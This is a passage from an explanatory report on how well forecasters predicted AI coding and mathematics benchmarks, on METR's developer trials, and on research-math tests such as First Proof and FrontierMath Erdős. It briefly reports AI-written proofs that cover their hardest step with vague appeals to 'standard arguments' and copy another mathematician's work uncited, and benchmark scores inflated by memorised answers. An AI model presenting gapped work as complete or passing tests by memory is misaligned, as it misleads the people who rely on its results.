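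An audit that OpenAI published on 23 February 2026 makes faulty tasks a much better explanation. OpenAI examined 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the task description.

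That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500. If a model can't pass these honestly, the highest fair score is about 84%, below both the 85% and 88% forecasts. This limit is approximate, because a model may happen to write a fix in the way the tests require, and OpenAI did not audit the problems that models usually solve.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse, because a programmer who has seen the scikit-learn fix can reproduce the exact warning, while an equally good one who hasn't seen it will fail. As scores approached saturation in 2026, the last few points may have depended more on memory than on skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

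Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI systems, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025 and intended it to be harder and cleaner. Its tasks require larger changes, cover projects in several programming languages, and use code that AI companies were less likely to have used in training. The best score rose from 23.3% at release to 80.3% in 2026, faster than the rise on Verified between 2024 and 2025.

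But about 30% of its tasks are broken too, according to one estimate. If nobody could pass those tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 70%, about ten points below the 80.3% a model has already scored. Either many of the broken tasks are too easy rather than too hard, or models have passed some of them by luck or memory. Better models and leaked answers would both raise scores, so the rise to 80.3% is good evidence that models have improved, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much.

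### FrontierMath and its corrected answers

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models were getting close to full marks on MATH. FrontierMath's first three tiers contain several hundred very hard problems, about a quarter at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. Each problem has an answer that a computer can check, such as a number, a matrix or a formula. In July 2025, Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 harder problems.

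The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was a score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The close match was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were much too low on average, later ones were somewhat too high, and the overall median fell between them.

The starting point was also less certain than it seemed. OpenAI's figure of about 25% for o3 came from its own tests, while Epoch AI measured 18.7% at best and used its own results to settle the forecast. Someone who expected a gain of 16 points from 25% could therefore have underestimated progress and still predicted the final score correctly.

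In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that fixed errors in 42% of its problems. Such errors can make a right answer count as wrong. With correct problems, a model might have scored well above 40.7% at the end of 2025, in which case the forecast was too low after all. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer of the survey expected the score to pass 50% easily and thought even 75% was reasonable. He later attributed his mistake to reading too much into the difficulty levels and o3's sudden jump, but the faulty problems may have made his estimate look worse than it was.

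The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, so Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. In July 2025, the best score on the original 50 problems was about 5%. The two scores come from different versions, but the corrections can't explain most of the difference. Even if 42% of the original answers were wrong and the best model of July 2025 had solved all of those problems, its corrected score would still have been less than 50%. Epoch AI also has a list of mathematical problems that nobody has solved, which tests something closer to research.

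### Why forecasts for 2025 were closer

The last column of the table compares actual and forecast scores as odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one unsolved. It uses odds rather than percentage points because a gain of five points means much more near the top of the scale than in the middle. A value of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a higher value means that models did better than predicted.

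| Forecaster and date | Benchmark and target date | Forecast | Result | Actual odds ÷ forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MATH, June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% | About 17 or more |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 73% | 69.6% | 0.8 |
| Hypermind, summer 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% | 1.3 |
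| Metaculus, July 2022 | MATH, June 2025 | 88% | At least 94.8% | About 2.5 or more |
| Metaculus, quoted June 2023 | MATH, by 2025 | 92% | 94.8% | 1.6 |
| Metaculus, quoted June 2023 | APPS, median year for 80% | 2027 | Still open | – |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.5 |
| AI Digest survey, around the end of 2024 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
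| AI Digest survey, around the end of 2024 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The two forecasts from August 2021 are the worst, and forecasters then had almost no trend to extend. Researchers had tested only a few models on MATH, and had not yet used written-out reasoning or taken the most common of many answers. The history of other benchmarks would have been a better guide. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. A forecaster who knew this might still have guessed 12.7% for MATH, but should have given a much higher probability to a big jump.

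By July 2022, Minerva had shown how much those methods could do, and forecasts for the following year were close, but forecasts made in 2022 for later years were still too low. Metaculus users expected a score of 88% in June 2025, and models passed that well before then. Before most of them had taken Minerva into account, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave only about a 5% chance that any model would score above 55% in 2024.

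Respondents to the AI Digest survey followed AI closely, had recent scores from several companies, and had to forecast only one year ahead. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That optimism doesn't seem to be why they did well, because respondents who gave later dates were slightly more accurate on the benchmarks, though the difference was too small to mean much.

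The respondents' ranges are better evidence of skill than the medians. Some respondents gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained it, and on FrontierMath 76.5% did. Both figures are close to 80%, so these respondents judged their own uncertainty well, unlike the Hypermind forecasters of 2021.

The same survey was less accurate about Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The median forecast for 2025 was 62%, and models reached 82%. Forecasters also continued to underestimate progress in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete half the time already looked clearly too low by early March. Forecasts for 2025 seem to have been better mainly because they covered a short period in which no new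 method changed the scores as much as Minerva had.

### The ability behind a score

In 2021, Steinhardt said he would be "super-impressed" by a model that solved 80% of MATH. Models had passed that score by 2024, and Metaculus users had predicted it well. But MATH grades only final answers, so someone could have predicted the score exactly and still been wrong about whether models could write a proof.

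FrontierMath's problems are much harder, but it also checks only answers. A model may work out a few small cases, notice a pattern and use it to guess the answer to the large case in the question. Epoch AI gives such guessing as one reason the tiers did not clearly separate problems models could solve from those they couldn't. A mathematician would still have to prove that the pattern always holds. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% therefore shows that a model can find the answers to very difficult problems, but not how often it could have proved them.

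Companies also have a strong reason to train their models for SWE-bench. Anthropic often puts it first when announcing a new model, and Epoch AI says some people's job is to improve this one score. Training a model on thousands of similar small Python repairs will probably improve its score more than its ability to plan a new program.

A high score in one subject doesn't guarantee an equally high score in another. A May 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page found that Claude models did better on software benchmarks, and worse on mathematical ones, than their overall level would suggest. Steinhardt had predicted that a single hypothetical model would be superhuman in both subjects. The gap in mathematics was shrinking in the newest Claude models, so it may not matter for long.

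Benchmark scores were also a poor guide to commercial success in the AI Digest survey. Respondents slightly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified but underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Evidently, customers were either paying for something that the coding score did not measure well or needed less improvement than forecasters expected before they would pay.

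Benchmarks that avoid these problems have become much harder to write. In a May 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI argues that new tests will have to give up at least one of four convenient features: using only text, taking little time, being easy to grade, and covering tasks that human experts still do better than models. MATH, FrontierMath and the original SWE-bench had all four at first, so researchers could test a new model cheaply and forecasters could follow its scores. Longer tasks that can't be graded automatically would be closer to real research and programming, but they need expert graders, who cost more and don't always agree.

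## Coding at work: controlled trials, code review and company data

A programmer's job includes deciding what a program should do, writing it, testing it, reviewing other people's changes and keeping old code working. Contests and benchmarks mostly test writing code. Researchers have studied more of the job by timing programmers on their own projects, counting the changes and releases they produce, and examining data from inside an AI company.

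### What a superhuman coder would have to do

In *AI 2027*, the scenario whose SWE-bench forecast was too high, AI takes over programming in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the "superhuman coder" that would do this as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as its best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would need 3,000 agents, each doing a month of the best engineer's coding in about a day.

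This is much stricter than beating the best individual at a contest, because it covers all the coding in AI research and adds requirements for speed and cost. It is less strict than doing the whole research job, because the superhuman coder has to carry out experiments but people can still choose which ones to run.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later switched to a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Although this is easier to picture than 3,000 fast agents, it is harder to observe because no company has to make that choice. A company might also prefer the AI even if it still did a few tasks badly, as long as the rest of its work was valuable enough.

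Lifland and Jurkovic also listed the abilities a model would still lack after mastering RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that people have worked on for up to eight hours. They and forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each ability would take. The table leaves out their separate estimate for longer tasks.

| Missing ability | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
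|---|---|---|---|
| Changing large codebases, of 500,000 lines or more | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Knowing the specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Being fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

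These are rough guesses. Lifland's 80% range for the second row runs from less than a month to almost four years. Still, he thought AI would take longer to learn to work without tests than to learn to handle a codebase 25 times as large. Contest judges and SWE-bench graders always supply the tests, so their scores do little to show whether he was right.

### Forecast dates and the pace of AI 2027

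The scenario's own forecasters thought 2027 was one of the most likely years for this milestone, but their median forecasts were later.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
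| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |

In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates about a year and a half earlier because coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, was particularly impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Customers were also paying for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

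Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in August. They also added a simple method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assume that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

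The answer depends a lot on the starting point. If uplift started at 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, the excess would need almost nine doublings and the date would move to 2030. His estimate of the growth rate relied heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure was the median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the apparent growth may come from the change of method.

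AI Futures Project has also graded the scenario as a whole. Early in 2026 it estimated progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in August it raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The speed-up of AI research was one of the measures furthest behind. In the scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, but the writers had come to think they had overestimated the speed-up even for 2025, the starting point.

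The group changed its view sharply in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would choose such a system over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Coding is a large part of that research, so the forecast implies that coding will be almost fully automated by then.

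The group wrote that post quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Less than three months earlier, it had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in its most aggressive model. Its forecast dates have moved by years in both directions within twelve months, which is a reason to give measurements of programmers' work more weight than the latest median forecast.

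### METR's trial in early 2025

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers described 246 tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use tools such as Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in language model.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), though both the developers and outside experts had expected it to save time. An expert who knows a project well can sometimes make a change faster than they can explain it to a model and correct the result.

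To compare tasks of different sizes, METR used estimates that developers had made before they knew whether they could use AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis of the later data, describes the method roughly as fitting this equation:

log(actual time) = *a* + *b* × log(estimated time without AI) + *c* × (1 if AI was allowed, otherwise 0)

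The coefficient *c* measures the effect of AI. If *c* is 0.17, a task done with AI takes about 1.19 times as long as one with the same estimate done without it, because e^0.17 is about 1.19. If *c* is −0.20, the task takes about 18% less time. Random assignment matters because developers would otherwise use AI on the tasks where they expected it to help, and those might have been quick anyway.

The trial was good evidence about experienced developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. The tools have since improved so quickly that it is now mostly of historical interest. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed is likely to stay relevant for longer, because companies still rely on programmers' estimates of how much AI helps them, and better models do not necessarily make those estimates more accurate.

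### A second trial and the tasks developers held back

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

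Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they had chosen themselves. This had hardly been a problem a year earlier. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

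Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure no saving.

The real bias was presumably smaller, since METR says only a minority of developers and tasks were affected. Lower pay than the first trial's $150 an hour also contributed. But METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI helped these developers, and the missing people are those who use AI most.

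Some of the remaining data were also hard to interpret:

- Developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken.
- Some said the quality of the finished work was different with AI, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

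Some developers also attempted different tasks because AI made them easy, which can inflate estimates of the time saved. A developer might have decided that a task wasn't worth 20 hours of work by hand. Finishing it in two hours with AI adds something useful, but it doesn't save 18 hours of work.

METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to go without AI, and METR would need more developers to detect the same effect. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also help, but the problems would be unfamiliar and might not resemble the developers' jobs. Shorter, better-paid experiments seem more promising, partly because people may accept a week without AI more readily than several months.

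### More code, but fewer extra releases

With field data, researchers can study the work people already do without asking them to give up AI. In a 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests was 2.09 times the baseline. The share that projects accepted stayed flat, as did the share they later reversed.

If both shares were flat, the number of accepted changes also roughly doubled, with no obvious fall in quality. That is a much bigger effect than METR measured. But the number of pull requests is a poor measure of value, because a programmer can split one change into several and a model can write long code where a few lines would do. Reviewers with twice as many changes to read may also spend less time on each, so a steady acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that reviews were as careful as before.

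Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured both coding activity and finished releases, and found that AI raised activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. With a 180% increase, each release involved about twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 divided by 1.3). Downloads did not rise to match the extra activity either, so there is little sign that users got much more out of the extra code.

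Human review probably explains part of the gap. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, quotes an October report by Ars Technica on a study of coding agents in which a human review "bottleneck" absorbed the efficiency gains. If a change takes an hour to write instead of a day but still waits a week for review, customers will hardly notice the difference. The effect may shrink as companies reorganise their work. Some of the extra activity may also go into internal tools, small repairs and documentation, which are useful without leading to a release.

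Measures of AI use track value even less closely. vibecodehq, a blog about AI coding, reports that Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use because employees were running agents needlessly to climb it, which raised costs without producing more work. The blog also describes a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made their work roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable. They may be right, but their estimates could be wrong in the same way as the forecasts in the 2025 trial.

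### The port of Bun

A single project can show what is possible under good conditions, though not what is typical. AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Porting means rebuilding an existing program in another language or for another platform. This port involved 535,496 lines of code, or almost 49,000 a day.

No programmer could write code that fast, so the agents outperformed the best individual on raw output. The project was also about the size that Lifland and Jurkovic meant by large codebases. But their milestone requires success on four out of five such projects, and one port cannot establish a success rate. People are also more likely to hear about a port that worked than one that a team abandoned after a week.

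A port is also an unusually well-specified task. The old program shows what the new one should do in almost any situation, so a model can run both and look for differences. The model doesn't have to work out what users want or negotiate a compromise between customers with conflicting requests. The Bun port is therefore much better evidence about how models handle large codebases than about how they work from vague descriptions.

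The supervising engineer's contribution is also hard to judge. The engineer spent 11 days on the work, which is very little for a project this large, but the result might have been much worse without someone who knew Bun well and could stop the agents from making a few serious mistakes. Programmers will also have to fix faults in the new code for years, and nobody can tell from 11 days of work how easy that will be.

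### Anthropic's own figures and METR's assessment

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself and has an interest in showing that its product works. Even an exact figure wouldn't measure Claude's share of the engineering, because a person may have decided what to build, rejected earlier versions and rewritten the most important function.

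Another of Anthropic's figures comes closer to measuring who directs the work. The company says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, which is another reason for caution. Still, the share rose quickly, and it was far below the share of code that Claude writes.

Neither figure is typical of programming in general. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of all commits (recorded changes to a project) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, at about 4%. This figure measures commits rather than merged code and leaves out every other AI tool, but Anthropic's engineers clearly used AI much more than most programmers did.

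METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

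The factor of 1.7 in the November forecast comes from Anthropic's own benchmark index, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, an increase of 0.9. Adding 80% of that increase, about 0.7, to the original speed of 1 gives 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.24 if the overall factor was 1.3, and 2.6 if it was 3. The Project's new forecast therefore depends heavily on a number in the middle of a very wide range.

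Staff reported much larger gains in informal polls on the company's Slack, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said a few months earlier with a previous model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

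The two figures could both be roughly right, because AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose half of a project's time goes on coding and half on waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If coding becomes 12 times as fast and nothing else changes, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its former time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast overall. The staff may also have overestimated the speedup, as the developers in the 2025 trial did.

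Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His explanation is reasonable, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. METR was at least willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although it agrees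 that catastrophic risks from them were low.

METR also gave two reasons its estimate might be too high. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But more automation could speed up progress further.

### From writing code to maintaining it

AI is very probably better than most professionals at writing a program that someone has described clearly. The contest wins support this for short programs, and the Bun port supports it for a large one. The evidence is less clear on whether AI writes better code than the best individual on ordinary projects. AI is certainly faster, but none of these studies had colleagues judge its work against that of a project's best engineer without knowing which was which.

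Models can also write and run tests, and contest systems have used this to find their own mistakes. It is less clear whether they test better than most professionals. A program that passes every test its author thought of can still do the wrong thing if the author misunderstood what the client wanted. Developers in METR's study noticed that they wrote different amounts of tests with and without AI, but METR did not measure which tests were better.

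There is no good evidence that AI is superhuman, in any sense, at specifying what a program should do. In METR's trials the developers chose the tasks, and in the Bun port the old program supplied most of the specification. The strict definition of a superhuman coder leaves the choice of research experiments to people, so meeting it would not show that AI is superhuman at specifying programs.

Code review still depends heavily on people, which makes it a bottleneck. If AI could review changes as well as a skilled colleague, companies could remove the bottleneck by letting AI approve them. But many may keep human reviewers for other reasons, such as legal responsibility or habit, so the bottleneck is only indirect evidence that AI reviewers aren't good enough. Researchers know least about maintenance. The rate of reversed changes stayed steady in the study by He and colleagues, which is encouraging,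 but some design mistakes take years to cause serious problems.

AI therefore does not yet meet the third reading of "superhuman", in which it outperforms a skilled worker at the whole job. METR found that Anthropic's researchers, who had access to the strongest models, still used them mainly as assistants. It also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Steinhardt had expected that in 2030 a model would run machine-learning experiments on its own while researchers gave direction and judged the results. Anthropic was already moving towards this way of working in October 2026.

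## Trials on research mathematics in which the failures are counted

Researchers who study programming can count hours, changes and releases. In research mathematics, most of the public evidence comes from AI companies' announcements of open problems that their models have solved. Even accurate announcements reveal very little about how often the models succeed, because the companies may have tried many other problems without success.

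### What a list of successes leaves out

Suppose a model has solved five open problems. If it was given six, it will probably solve another similar problem, but if it was given 5,000, the chance is about one in a thousand. To tell these cases apart, someone has to list the problems before the model starts and then report the result for every one. A list made afterwards is much less useful, because it is too easy to decide that a problem the model failed was badly posed or was never part of the test.

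In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They complain that announcements also tend to leave out the cost, how much mathematicians guided the model, how much of the solution was already in the literature, and how other models would have done on the same problem.

The reported cost of AI solutions can be very misleading when it leaves out failed attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a selection of ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra and put the computing needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. A few weeks later, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported on its own trial of a pre-release Astra, which had solved five difficult open problems. The cheapest successful attempts on those five cost about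 $1,600 in total, but all the attempts together, including the failures, cost more than $220,000.

### First Proof, before and after it had rules

First Proof tests AI on mathematicians' unpublished questions. Its first batch, in February 2026, had hardly any rules, and anyone could try with any system. The organisers posted ten questions with encrypted answers and released the solutions about a week later. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company ran an internal model on all ten. OpenAI first claimed six correct solutions but withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

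That can be read as a success rate, but the organisers did not officially verify any of the results and, according to Nature, there was no independent way to rule out human help. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* describes ten problems from fields as different as computability theory and random differential equations. Each had an expert-checked proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. The contributors promised not to work for AI companies during the project.

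Four systems then received the problems at the end of May and had 24 hours to return proofs of all ten without human help. The organisers set no limit on computing costs. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were programs built by university teams that call publicly available models. Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 proofs without knowing which system had written each one, and at least two of them read each proof. The fortieth proof was missing because of a technical fault.

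For seven of the ten problems, at least one system wrote a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. For two more, systems wrote proofs that a mathematician might have been able to fix with a lot of work. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry. Seven is the combined total for all four systems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system alone with six or seven basically correct solutions.

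This share depends on how the organisers chose the problems. They let contributors test candidate problems on several other models for half an hour each, and dropped one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. None of those models solved any of the final ten, so the set is probably harder than a random selection of statements from current research. But every problem had a fairly short proof, which an open problem may not have.

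In their comments, the referees often noted that the routine parts of a proof were worked out in great detail, while the hardest step was supported only by a reference to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the claimed result. A busy reader could easily miss such a gap because the rest of the proof looks so careful.

The systems also did best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the proof of an earlier result by the same mathematician. Several solutions copied his labels and wording, in places line by line, without citing him. The organisers remark that a human who submitted such a solution would be accused of plagiarism. Still, plenty of honest research consists of noticing that an old proof works in a new setting, and the systems could do more than that. One solved the problem on random differential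 equations by a method that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

The organisers planned a third batch, with a similar process, for August to October 2026.

### Famous and forgotten Erdős problems

Every First Proof problem already had a solution. To test AI on unsolved problems, many people have used questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects Erdős's questions on a website. In August 2026 it listed 1,217, of which 652 were open.

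A count of solved Erdős problems mixes great achievements with very small ones. Bloom says that many of those solved by AI were obscure, had been forgotten by mathematicians, and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching system on all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, without selecting among them. Formal Conjectures is a library of open problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the system resolved nine of the statements, or 2.5%.

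Those nine statements came from seven of Bloom's numbered problems, and he counts only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, the system settled two out of three parts of one and only a variant of another. The answer to the last depends on the definition of "density". The system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and a version with a third definition is still open. The Lean proofs were valid, but they did not always answer the question Erdős had asked.

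### FrontierMath Open Problems

Epoch AI has tried two ways of grading answers that nobody knows in advance. One, FrontierMath Open Problems, uses 50 unsolved problems whose solutions are objects, such as graphs or polynomials, that are hard to find but easy to check. Each problem comes with a program that checks answers, so the model doesn't need to write a proof.

Most open problems don't fit this format, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. The checking programs are also hard to write. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs for checking them would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind.

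AI had solved two of the 50 problems by about August, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. It had solved none in the two hardest categories, "Major Advance" and "Breakthrough". If Epoch AI's estimate that 30 to 45 of the problems are solvable is right, AI had solved between 4% and 7% of the solvable ones. This percentage counts what AI has solved so far, and doesn't measure one model's success rate on a fixed budget.

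### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI's newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, uses Lean instead. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that he considered among the most interesting and difficult still open. He required that a human who solved any of them could publish the solution in a high-level journal. Bloom acknowledges that his choice is personal. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, one of his favourite subjects, so a single new idea might conceivably solve several at once.

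A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, which ends when it succeeds, spends $300 or reaches 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program checks that the model has proved exactly the given statement, without adding assumptions or redefining a term.

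Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. It solved a third problem in the same run, but Epoch AI did not count it because the solution cost $405, which was over the spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices at the time of the run, and Epoch AI's estimate was too low, so Astra was able to spend well over $500 on each problem. Its score under a $500 limit would therefore have been 4%.

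The problem that just missed the limit is probably the oldest open question Erdős left, from 1931. No two different selections from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have the same sum, and Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be. For a set of *n* numbers, doubling each time gives a largest number of 2^(*n*−1), which is half of 2^*n*. Tom Bohman had found sets in which it is only about 22% of 2^*n*. Erdős conjectured that this percentage could not fall below some fixed positive value, but Astra proved that it can be as small as anyone likes if the set is large enough.

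Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to its tools.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

That makes five of the 68 problems solved over all attempts. At a total of more than $220,000, each solved problem cost about $44,000, compared with the roughly $10,000 that Adamczewski and Bloom calculate for the benchmark run. Some of the extra money went on solving the same problems again. This was still useful, because the six disproofs of problem 74 seem to contain three different arguments, as do the four proofs of problem 126, which suggests that Astra was not just repeating one lucky idea.

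Bad luck doesn't explain most of the failures either. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts with Astra on 56 of the other problems, two to five on each, and none succeeded. A few more attempts at the same price would probably not have helped much.

The low scores came only weeks after models from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly got full marks on the olympiad in the private test. A model can evidently get full marks on a contest paper and still score zero here. But a zero is weak evidence that a model is bad at research, because human mathematicians had also failed to solve any of the 68 problems, often for decades.

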